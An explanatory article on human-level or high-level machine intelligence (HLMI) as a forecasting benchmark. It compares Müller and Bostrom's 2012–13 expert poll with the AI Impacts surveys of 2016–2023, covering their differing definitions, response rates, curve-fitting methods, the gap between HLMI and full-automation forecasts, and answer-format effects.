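# Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a forecasting benchmark

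## What HLMI means and the poll that introduced it

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as ...". Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom gave the term this definition in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for a poll of experts they ran in 2012 and 2013, when both worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Other researchers have since asked larger groups of AI specialists about HLMI, often defining it differently. People who quote the answers tend to present them as the date when experts expect human-level AI.

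A dated forecast needs an event that either has or has not happened by the date. "AI will be very capable by 2040" is so vague that it can hardly turn out wrong. Two people who both say 2040 for "human-level AI" may be thinking of different machines, one of a program that can hold a conversation and the other of a robot that can run a restaurant kitchen. A stated threshold lets researchers pool many people's answers and ask the same question again years later, as Müller and Bostrom hoped someone would.

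### Why a new term, and what became of it

Müller and Bostrom wanted as many replies as possible, so they avoided terms that might put experts off. Experts disagree about what intelligence is and whether it has a single scale, and Müller and Bostrom called "human-level intelligence" "a rather elusive notion that generates resistance". Existing terms such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, the label of a minority of researchers who pursue general AI directly) would have tied the questionnaire to one camp. They therefore defined the threshold by what a machine can do, rather than by a general human level, and gave it a name they described as newly coined. They thought a machine that met the definition would very likely also pass the classic Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell machine from person.

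The human yardstick survived in the words "a typical human", and one expert wrote back that they could not say what a typical human is. (Müller and Bostrom talked this person into answering anyway.)

The abbreviation was not new either. In January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom polled a conference at the same institute about "human-level machine intelligence", which they shortened to HLMI (*Machine Intelligence Survey*, 2011). Bostrom also uses the full phrase as the ordinary term in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book for which he and Müller collected their answers. A discussion guide to the book, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, lists the poll's results as dates for "human-level AI". In a 2015 TED talk (transcribed in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*), Bostrom said the survey had asked about human-level machine intelligence, meaning the ability to do "almost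 any job at least as well as an adult human". The questionnaire had asked about most professions, which is an easier threshold, so his listeners heard its dates applied to a harder one. The 2016 paper makes a similar change in its closing pages, where the experts expect AI to "reach overall human ability" by 2040–50.

*AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), from the research project AI Impacts, notes that HLMI can stand for either "human-level machine intelligence" or "high-level machine intelligence", and that its definition varies between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) deliberately uses the abbreviation for both. Anyone who quotes a date for HLMI therefore needs to say which definition it relies on.

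### Where definitions differ

The definitions differ most visibly in how much human work a machine must be able to do. Müller and Bostrom required "most" professions, and Sandberg and Bostrom "virtually all cognitive tasks". Zhang and colleagues required more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while Grace and colleagues, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

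Müller and Bostrom's definition compares machines with a typical human. A typical human cannot perform surgery, so read literally, the definition sets an absurdly low bar for the surgeon's job. They presumably meant a typical surgeon. Zhang and colleagues removed the ambiguity by specifying "the median human paid to do that task".

Respondents to the 2012–13 poll found further gaps, and the two authors put their remarks online as PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and reward), complained that the questions assumed people working without technological aids, when a lawyer with good software is harder to match than one without it. Caspar Bowden asked whether the definition assumed android robots, since an AI without a body could be an ordinary accountant or doctor but not a tennis player. Argyris Dentsoras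 thought that HLMI should include physical work. Sandberg and Bostrom had avoided this problem by using the word "cognitive".

The comments diverge most over whether HLMI has to be one system. An anonymous respondent asked whether a program built for a single profession qualifies, and thought that if it does, machines might already have reached HLMI. J. Mark Bishop could imagine different machines matching people in different, tightly specified professions, but not one machine that covers most professions simultaneously, and he wrote that this forced him to answer "never". The two respondents may agree about what any particular machine will be able to do, but on one reading HLMI may already exist and on the other it never will. Zhang and colleagues settled the point by asking what machines can do "collectively".

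Müller and Bostrom's definition sets no condition on cost, so a machine that did an accountant's work at a hundred times an accountant's salary would meet it. AI Impacts found that the term "human-level" often leaves cost unspecified. Müller and Bostrom asked when HLMI would exist, which suggests they meant feasibility (whether machines could do the work) and not adoption (whether employers use them for it), but they did not say so. Grace and colleagues explicitly told respondents to consider only feasibility.

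Müller and Bostrom wrote that, in hindsight, they might have done better to specify what "most" means in "most professions", and whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. Suppose an economy has ten professions and three of them employ 70% of all workers. A system that masters only the other seven meets the first definition but not the second, because those seven employ just 30% of workers. The reverse is true of a system that masters only the three large ones. Which reading is stricter therefore depends on which jobs machines learn first.

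Another drawback of counting professions, which the anonymous respondent also noticed, is that someone has to decide where one profession ends and the next begins. "Scientist" can be one profession or hundreds. If a statistician splits one of the three large professions into eleven specialities, without any change in the system or in anyone's job, the economy has twenty professions instead of ten. The system that mastered seven then drops from 70% of professions to 35% and no longer qualifies as HLMI.

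### Earlier polls

Müller and Bostrom phrased their questions so that readers could compare the answers with those of earlier polls. The oldest is one that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973, of 67 British and American computer scientists. They were roughly divided between expecting computers with adult human intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50 years, by the account in AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. (Müller and Bostrom reprint the results as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are more likely head counts.)

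Participants at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, voted on the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 41% went to "more than 50 years" and 41% to "never". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* relays two doubts from Luke Muehlhauser: many of the voters were probably students, and some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. Either could help explain why the votes look far more sceptical than the answers to the poll taken six years later.

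Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 poll came closest in form. They received 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%, and the median respondent gave 2028 for a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. The next poll changed both the definition and the people surveyed, so comparing the two polls cannot separate the effects of those changes.

### The poll of 2012–13

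Müller and Bostrom emailed invitations to four groups:

- Participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), which Müller had organised. Most were theorists, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily.
- Participants in two conferences on AGI in Oxford in December 2012, which the two authors had organised or hosted. Most did technical work and favoured a return to general intelligence as the goal of AI research.
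- Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), a body of published researchers.
- The 100 most-cited living authors in AI (TOP100), according to Microsoft's academic search engine. This group was older and more senior than academics in general.

Respondents were first asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, partly so that they would think about what it involves before estimating when it would arrive. They were then asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and give the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% "probability for such HLMI to exist". They could pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". Later researchers call this the fixed-probabilities format, because respondents are given the probabilities and supply the years.

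The assumption excludes disruptions such as war and economic collapse, so the experts' dates apply only if research continues. An expert who feared a serious interruption would have given later dates without the assumption.

| Group | Replies | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% | Mean year for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
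| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

The headline year, 2040, is the AGI group's median. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. AGI conference-goers supplied 72 of the 170 replies (42%). Together with the Thessaloniki participants, they supplied 68%, all from conferences that the pollsters had organised or hosted. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh reused the definition but objected that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts in AI. For the view of the most-cited researchers, 2050 is the better figure. The number of people who replied was somewhat lower than 170, because Müller and Bostrom counted anyone in two groups twice.

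In the bottom row, 2040 is the median and 2081 is the mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 3000, the median is 2040 and the mean is 2231, because the one distant answer raises the mean without changing the median. Respondents to the poll could pick 4000 but no year before 2012, so extreme answers could only make the mean later. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thought, but it hides how much the answers varied. The standard deviation of the 50% answers, a measure of their spread, was 153 years.

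Both averages leave out people who ticked "never". Two respondents did so for the 10% probability, seven (4.1%) for the 50% and 28 (16.5%) for the 90%. Counting "never" as later than any year would make the medians later, with little effect on the 50% date but more on the 90% date. If everyone else gave a year, the 90% median would move to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, somewhere after 2075.

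Answers to the opening question suggest that more respondents doubted HLMI was possible than ticked "never" when asked for dates. Some 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, chose the option that no method will ever contribute to HLMI, but only seven ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI. The rest must have skipped the date questions or given a year despite their earlier answer.

Two more questions concerned what would happen after HLMI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and a 75% chance within thirty. The thirty-year figure was 90% for the AGI group and 50% for the most-cited authors. On average, respondents gave a 31% probability that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

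### The people who did not answer

Nearly 70% of the invitations got no reply. If sceptics were more likely to ignore the email, the poll's dates for HLMI are too early. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* and gave a keynote at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought that people who talked of imminent superintelligence did not understand how all work in AI had failed, and that even drawing up the questions was a waste of time. Tom Ziemke, who did reply, complained more mildly that most of the questionnaire made sense only for people who believe that HLMI is possible.

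Müller and Bostrom tested whether non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did. They drew a random sample of 28 people who had not replied, 11 from the Thessaloniki group and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the most-cited group gave 50% dates that were on average 25 years earlier than their group's median. The one from the Thessaloniki group gave a 50% date 55 years later than that group's median but 9 years earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom conceded that so small a sample "forbids confident judgment", but reported no support for the idea that non-respondents expected HLMI later.

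That is fair but limited, because the other 25 also ignored a personal appeal, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's attitude would most likely be among them. Müller and Bostrom did not follow up with the Greek association, where nine in ten members had not replied, because they could not tell who had.

They wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception" among experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions. They also knew that forecasts of AI tend to put it about 25 years away, whenever they are made, and their own headline date of 2040 was 27 or 28 years away.

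## The same question repeated: the AI Impacts surveys since 2016

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times since 2016, is the closest thing to a repeat of Müller and Bostrom's poll. Grace's team made Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI much stricter and used the new wording in every survey.

### A stricter definition

In the AI Impacts surveys, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

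| | Müller and Bostrom | AI Impacts surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work | Most human professions | Every task |
| Standard | At least as good as a typical human | Better than human workers |
| Cost | No condition | Cheaper than human workers |
| Human help for the machine | Not mentioned | None ("unaided") |
| Work where being human is itself an advantage | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Feasibility or adoption | Not stated | Feasibility |

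The most important change is from "most" to "every". Machines that could do everything except cut hair would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but not Grace's. The stricter wording also settles the old dispute about whether HLMI includes physical work, since folding a shirt is a task. It leaves open whether machines have to beat the average worker or the best one.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that the team changed the definition partly because it feared experts had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* points out that a harder threshold should produce later dates, all else equal.

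The definition came with two instructions. The first was to ignore aspects of tasks "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as "being accepted as a jury member". Without this instruction, HLMI could never arrive if courts admitted only human jurors, however well a machine weighed evidence. Respondents had to decide for themselves how far the exclusion reaches, such as whether it covers nursery teaching because some parents will always want a human teacher. The second instruction was "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a hospital that refuses to buy a capable surgical robot does not delay HLMI.

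*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the definition without either instruction, but both were already in the 2016 survey, as AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows. Both appear again in the questionnaires for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). All three surveys also kept Müller and Bostrom's assumption that science continues without major disruption.

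### Who answered

Grace's team invited people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 these were two machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. In 2022 it invited a random half of the authors from the same two conferences, because another survey was using the other half. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and offered $50 for taking part after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate.

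| Survey | Replies | Answers on HLMI | Year for 10% | Year for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 259 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) | 461 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |

Fewer people answered the HLMI question than took the survey, mainly because the team gave most questions to a random subset of respondents. Others got a similar question about the full automation of labor and gave much later dates, which the next section covers.

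### From three answers to one year

No respondent in 2023 had to write "2047". The team calculated that year in four steps.

1. Each person supplies three points. Half of the respondents name the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half give its probability in 10, 20 and 40 years. Take someone who answers 5, 20 and 50 years, which were the median answers to the first version in 2023.
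2. The analysts fit a smooth curve to the three points. They use the cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at zero on the survey date and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers fix its form, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, and the analysts choose the pair that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the curve's probabilities and the person's own. With *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 16.9 years, the curve reaches 10%, 50% and 90% after about 5, 20 and 53 years, so it fits this person well.
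3. For each future year, they average the heights of everybody's curves: P(t) = [P₁(t) + P₂(t) + … + Pₙ(t)] / n. The result is the aggregate forecast.
4. They read off the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

Averaging the years directly would not work because some people answer "never". The team entered this in 2023 as 100 million years, and the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI came to about 457,000 years. In the team's method, someone who answers "never" contributes a curve that stays near zero, which makes the aggregate date somewhat later but cannot outweigh everyone else's answers. Müller and Bostrom had left such people out of their averages.

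In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Tom Adamczewski checked how much these choices matter. A gamma curve usually cannot pass through three arbitrary points, and it fitted more than 15% of the answers extremely badly. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance after 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that match every answer exactly, the aggregate forecast barely changed.

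The choice between mean and median in step 3 matters much more. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. In the 2023 data, taking medians gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, because a confident minority no longer raises the start of the curve and a doubtful minority no longer lowers the end. The 50% year of 2047 changes little, but the 10% year of 2027 depends heavily on people who expect HLMI very soon. Among respondents asked about a date ten years ahead, the mean probability was 18.3% and the median was 10%.

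Adamczewski used the median but had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. The 50% year in that reanalysis, 2073, comes from pooling the HLMI answers with those on the automation of all occupations, so it is not an alternative estimate for HLMI alone.

### How the date moved

Between 2016 and 2022 the 50% year moved only from 2061 to 2060, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37 mostly because six years had passed. Over the next fourteen months the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, which left a wait of 24 years. Müller and Bostrom noted that forecasters tend to put AI 25 years away whenever they are asked. The 10% year, by contrast, was later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey.

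The drop after 2022 is unlikely to be due to chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the two years' answers from people who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, using Yuen's test, which discards the most extreme answers before comparing means. The expected wait fell by about 12.5 years, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7.5 to 17.5 years. If opinion had not changed, a difference at least that large would appear in about one in 10,000 such comparisons (p = 0.0001).

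The wider sample does not explain the 13-year drop. To check whether the four new venues had brought in people with different views, Grace and colleagues split the 2023 sample into those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who had not. The two groups' 50% years for HLMI differed by about three months.

Because the wording stayed the same, a change of definition cannot explain it either. That leaves a real change in what AI researchers think, and the obvious candidate for a cause is the progress they had just watched, including the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The surveys cannot confirm the cause, and since each round drew a fresh sample, they do not follow individuals as they change their minds. (In 2019 Zhang and colleagues did recontact 49 of the 2016 respondents, but with a different definition.)

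Repeating a question does not make the forecasts accurate. If every respondent relies on the same mistaken assumption, asking them again in the same words will reproduce the error, and surveying more people will only give a more precise estimate of the same mistaken forecast.

The published results are also out of date. Grace's team ran a fourth round in 2024, but in June 2026 its website still listed the results as "coming soon". The latest published forecasts therefore come from October 2023, before nearly three years of rapid AI progress.

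### Disagreement behind the average

Individual answers vary widely. In 2023, when Adamczewski set aside the lowest and highest 15% of answers, the estimated time until a 50% chance of HLMI still ranged from 7 to 50 years. Among people asked for the probability 40 years ahead, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 10% to 95%. The narrow band around the aggregate curve in the published charts shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how closely respondents agreed.

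Respondents do not seem to know how much they disagree with one another. In 2023, 44% said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and only 10% said "a lot".

Where respondents studied predicts their answers better than seniority or citations do. In 2016, the aggregate 50% date was 30 years away for those who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years away for those who had been undergraduates in North America. That gap is three times as large as the change in the overall 50% date between 2016 and 2023. Respondents who had studied in Asia also expected HLMI significantly sooner in the two later surveys. In 2023 their date was 11 years earlier than that of all other respondents combined, a smaller gap but not directly comparable with the 2016 one, which was between Asia and North America only.

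Because of this gap, the headline year depends on who is in the sample. People educated in Asia made up about 31% of respondents in 2016 and about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question in 2023. By a rough calculation, this increase could account for a year or two of the 14-year change. People educated in Asia were also somewhat less likely than others to reply in 2023, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

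### Grace's reply to critics

Grace answered the surveys' critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Much of the *FAQ* defends the findings on the risk of human extinction, but several replies also apply to the HLMI dates.

Grace replied to the complaint that 15% is a low response rate by saying that it is normal or better for a survey of this kind. A review of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but rates of around 10% for invitation lists as long as this one. Some critics inferred from the small number of answers to particular questions that people were skipping them. Grace pointed out that the team shows each question to a random subset of respondents, and that on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

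Others suspected that people already worried about AI were more likely to take part. But the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and just 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

These are good answers to the charge that the surveys misrepresent the field, but they don't rule out that people who reply hold different opinions from people who don't. The team could compare the two groups only on public facts such as gender, region and citations. Refusals like Hubert Dreyfus's also still occur. In 2024, when people declined to take part, the team invited them to explain why. Only 12 did. Two of them said one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from this sort of research.

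Grace listed three serious weaknesses:

- Experts give inconsistent answers when the team words a question differently, and their answers vary so much that most of them must be fairly inaccurate.
- It is unclear what respondents have in mind when they put a probability on "extremely bad outcomes".
- Some bias from non-response probably remains, and the team could do more to measure it, for instance by paying some people much more than $50.

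Only the first matters for HLMI. Grace concedes there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. The defence is that policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than whatever a policymaker happens to assume.

### Forecasts against events

HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can score forecasts of its date yet. The surveys also ask about narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The team defined "feasible" for these tasks to mean that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to.

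In mid-2016, respondents expected AI to be able to write a high-school history essay worthy of a high grade by about 2026, and simple sorting programs in Python by 2024. ChatGPT and its successors could do both by 2023, earlier than forecast. Respondents were too optimistic about robots folding laundry, which they expected a robot to do as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about the start of 2022. No robot could do this at that time.

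A fair test of the forecasts has to count hits across the whole list, not just a few examples, because about half of the tasks given a 50% chance of being achieved by some date should miss it. In 2016, respondents gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026, so a full count is possible.

In 2023 the team added a task in which an AI receives a list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and has to "solve one without more input from humans". Respondents put the 50% date for this later than 2047, their 50% date for HLMI. This order can make sense because HLMI only has to outdo human workers, and human mathematicians had not solved these problems either.

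The AI must also work "without more input from humans", so it has not completed the task if mathematicians steer it towards a proof after handing over the problem. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do mathematics of this kind.

Accuracy on short-term forecasts does not show whose HLMI date is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

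### How near HLMI is depends on the definition

As of late 2026, the two definitions give different answers about how close HLMI is. The evidence from office work is mainly relevant to the "most professions" definition. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI company Anthropic, found that 26% of US adults who use AI at work say it cuts the time they need for some task to a quarter or less. More than half of Anthropic's staff think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers think so of their own jobs. Anthropic's staff know the technology better, but their jobs are also unusually well suited to it.

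Grace's definition requires machines to work "unaided", so a tool that only saves a worker time does not meet it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the scientists came back to have the output clarified, checked or revised, and they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. The follow-up rate is weak evidence either way, since a scientist may follow up on a good answer or fail to notice a bad one, but ChatGPT does not appear to be doing the scientists' jobs unaided.

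Physical work is a separate hurdle. One task on the AI Impacts list is to wire a new house with only the information an electrician would get. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, and house wiring was one of the six exceptions (Grace et al.).

Under the "every task" definition, machines fall short of HLMI as long as a job like this one still needs an electrician, however good they become at office work. Under the "most professions" definition, clumsy robots are an obstacle only if at least half of all professions are physical. If most professions are desk jobs, HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's sense could arrive within a few years with hardly any progress in robotics, though AI would still have to do whole jobs and not just speed up parts of them.

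Under Grace's definition, HLMI arrives when machines master the last remaining task, whereas under Müller and Bostrom's it arrives when they master roughly half of all professions. Better office software can therefore bring Müller and Bostrom's HLMI much closer without changing when Grace's arrives, unless the software also speeds up robotics research.

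## Randomised comparisons: tasks, occupations and answer formats

Some respondents to the AI Impacts surveys were randomly assigned to forecast the full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of HLMI. FAOL is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, the FAOL group's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116, 69 years later than the HLMI group's, even though the two events sound the same.

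When two separate surveys disagree, the cause may be the wording, the people or the year. Random assignment within one survey rules out the last two. Because chance decides who gets which question, each group should have about the same share of optimists, and the two groups would give roughly the same answer to the same question. With 1,714 people in one group and 774 in the other, chance can't plausibly explain a gap of decades, let alone in three surveys in a row. The group that answered 2047 would therefore have answered something close to 2116 if it had received the other questions.

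### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

Under the FAOL definition, an occupation is "fully automatable" when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. As with HLMI, respondents are asked to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human and to think of feasibility rather than adoption.

| Survey | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL, 50% year | Gap | HLMI, 10% year | FAOL, 10% year | Answers on FAOL |
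|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2025 | 2036 | 97 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 2029 | 2050 | 202 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 2027 | 2037 | 774 |

(Grace and colleagues also print 2138 for the 2016 FAOL date, which fits the wait of 122 years in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*)

FAOL forecasts are much less stable than HLMI forecasts. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date hardly changed while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. The FAOL date then moved 48 years earlier in fourteen months. Small samples explain some of this. Grace and colleagues estimate that, among people who named a year for a 50% chance, the expected wait fell by about 38 years between 2022 and 2023 (95% confidence interval: 13 to 62 years).

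The order of the two dates is stranger than the size of the gap. If an occupation is just a large, complicated task, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL has to arrive no later than HLMI. In symbols, for any year *t*:

P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*)

Grace (2017) pointed out in *Some survey results!* that respondents predicted FAOL much later than HLMI, although FAOL logically has to come first. The definition of FAOL even refers to an occupation as a task: "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task".

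On a weaker reading, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and being able to do each task separately doesn't guarantee being able to do the whole job, so FAOL could come a little after HLMI. Grace and colleagues allow for this but still expect the two to be close together.

In 2023, respondents showed the same inversion for single jobs, putting the automation of surgeons and of AI researchers later than HLMI. Putting famous unsolved mathematics problems after HLMI could be excused because human workers hadn't solved them either, but people already do both of these jobs.

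Different respondents answered the HLMI and FAOL questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The contradiction is between the answers of the two groups, drawn from the same population, to two framings of the question.

### What could explain it

**Disruption.** Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. FAOL respondents could allow for war or economic collapse, which would make their dates later. In Adamczewski's tabulation, HLMI respondents gave an average probability of 34.7% for the next 20 years, and FAOL respondents gave 12.3%. If HLMI implies FAOL and disruption accounts for the whole difference, respondents would have to put the chance of 20 years without major disruption at no more than about 35% (12.3 / 34.7), and so the chance of a major disruption at about 65% or more.

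The same calculation for the next ten years (6.0% against 18.3%) gives 67%. Nearly all the danger would therefore have to fall in the first decade, which is an odd thing to believe about war or collapse. It also fits badly with the answers to the other questions in the FAOL block, none of which included the no-disruption assumption. The median respondent given fixed dates put the chance that retail salespeople would be automatable at 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073. People who expected science to break down in the 2020s are unlikely to have been so confident.

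Respondents may have forecast adoption despite the instruction to consider feasibility, because "full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like a description of an economy in which nobody works. Grace and colleagues thought this possible from their experience of testing the questions. However, the FAOL group received more warnings against this than the HLMI group. AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire repeats the instruction halfway through the FAOL block, and the definition refers to machines that "could be built".

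The order of the jobs is better evidence about whether respondents were thinking about adoption. If they were, they should have given later dates to jobs where law, custom or customers would slow it. AI researchers need no licence and have no patients, and AI companies would presumably be the quickest employers to install a machine that did the work better for less. Yet respondents put AI researchers last of the four named jobs, after surgeons.

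Respondents may have taken "task" to mean desk work and "occupation" to include manual work, a possibility Grace and colleagues also raised. The gap would then mean that they expected robotics to take about 70 years to catch up with software. But when asked about physical tasks directly, respondents didn't treat them as especially distant. They gave even odds that a robot could wire a new house within 17 years, which is sooner than HLMI, and that robots could fold laundry and assemble LEGO sooner still.

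The FAOL group also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. The most popular category, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical work, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, who include surgeons, came third with 56, ahead of management (49) and the arts, entertainment and sport (39). People who thought hands were the main obstacle would have named plumbers. (They had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have put computing in their minds.)

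A more promising version of the same idea is that "task" suggests something short and well specified. Writing a contract is a task, but few people would use that word for keeping a difficult client for ten years, which is also part of a lawyer's job. On this reading, machines could do every task decades before they could do every job, so the forecasts don't contradict each other.

Answers about AI research fit this well. In 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to take a one-sentence research question, run the study and write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference in about 19 years. Although this is a large part of an AI researcher's work, they expected the occupation to be automated only after HLMI. In 2016, when the HLMI date was 45 years away, the date for automating AI researchers was 80 years away among respondents who had studied in Europe and over 100 among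 those who had studied in Asia or North America. Grace warned readers at the time that a "math researcher" should come later than "math research" for the same reason.

Before reaching the FAOL question, respondents forecast when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and forecast that too. A respondent who had just given that occupation 100 years could not sensibly give all occupations 60. The HLMI question did not first ask respondents to think of a task that would be hard to automate. Machines can do every task only once they can do the hardest one, so a respondent who doesn't try to identify the hardest task will probably give too early a date.

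In *SSC Journal Club*, an essay on the 2016 results, the Slate Star Codex blogger asked which job could possibly take 40 years longer to automate than AI research, and suspected framing effects or a misunderstood question. Respondents had to name a job in the survey, so they did have one in mind.

In 2016 and 2022, people had not seen the list of narrow tasks before they answered the HLMI question, so easy examples on the list could not have led them to give earlier HLMI dates in the same way. The 2022 questionnaire puts HLMI in the first of its seven parts and the tasks in the fifth, and the gap was widest that year. AI Impacts changed the order of some questions in 2023, so the examples may have had some effect in that survey.

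The most likely explanation combines the last two, in which HLMI respondents pictured a collection of ordinary tasks and FAOL respondents pictured particular people's jobs, including the hardest one they could think of. The surveys can't confirm this, because the two groups' questions differed in unit of work, label, preceding questions and assumptions all at once. Random assignment shows that these differences together cause the 69-year gap, but not how much each contributes. Measuring that would require varying them one at a time, for example by giving some people the four jobs and then the HLMI question, and others the FAOL question with nothing before it.

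### The same question in two answer formats

Another possibility is that many respondents have no settled forecast and make one up from whatever the question brings to mind. The best evidence for this comes from a much smaller change in wording.

The software randomly assigned half of the respondents to the fixed-probabilities format and half to the fixed-years format, in which they gave probabilities for given dates. Each person kept the same format throughout. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the format, because the definition, the assumption and the event are identical.

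Respondents in both formats give points on the same curve of probability over time, so someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of existing in 20 years should answer "20 years" when given 50% and "50%" when given 20 years. In 2023, however, the aggregate 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away among people who supplied years and 34 years away among people who supplied probabilities.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the same effect of answer format for every forecasting question in the 2016 survey and in the pilot studies before it. A regression in the paper, which adjusts for region, seniority, citations and gender, gives the fixed-probabilities format a coefficient of −0.34 on the logarithm of the years until HLMI (p = 0.04). Since e^−0.34 is about 0.71, people who supplied years gave waits about 29% shorter than otherwise similar people who supplied probabilities.

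Psychologists had documented the same difference in other forecasts, but their work doesn't clearly show which format is more accurate. Grace's team therefore gives the two equal weight. This is reasonable given the uncertainty, but it means that the published 2023 estimate of a 24-year wait for HLMI combines answers from two groups that differed by a factor of two.

### All four combinations

Crossing the two questions with the two formats gives four groups of respondents. These are their median answers in 2023, before any curve fitting, as Adamczewski tabulated them:

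| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% after 5 years, **50% after 20**, 90% after 50 | 10% after 40 years, **50% after 70**, 90% after 100 |
| Fixed years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, **50% within 40** | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, **10% within 50** |

(The last date for HLMI is 40 years and not 50 because of a slip in an earlier survey, which the team kept so that the results would stay comparable.)

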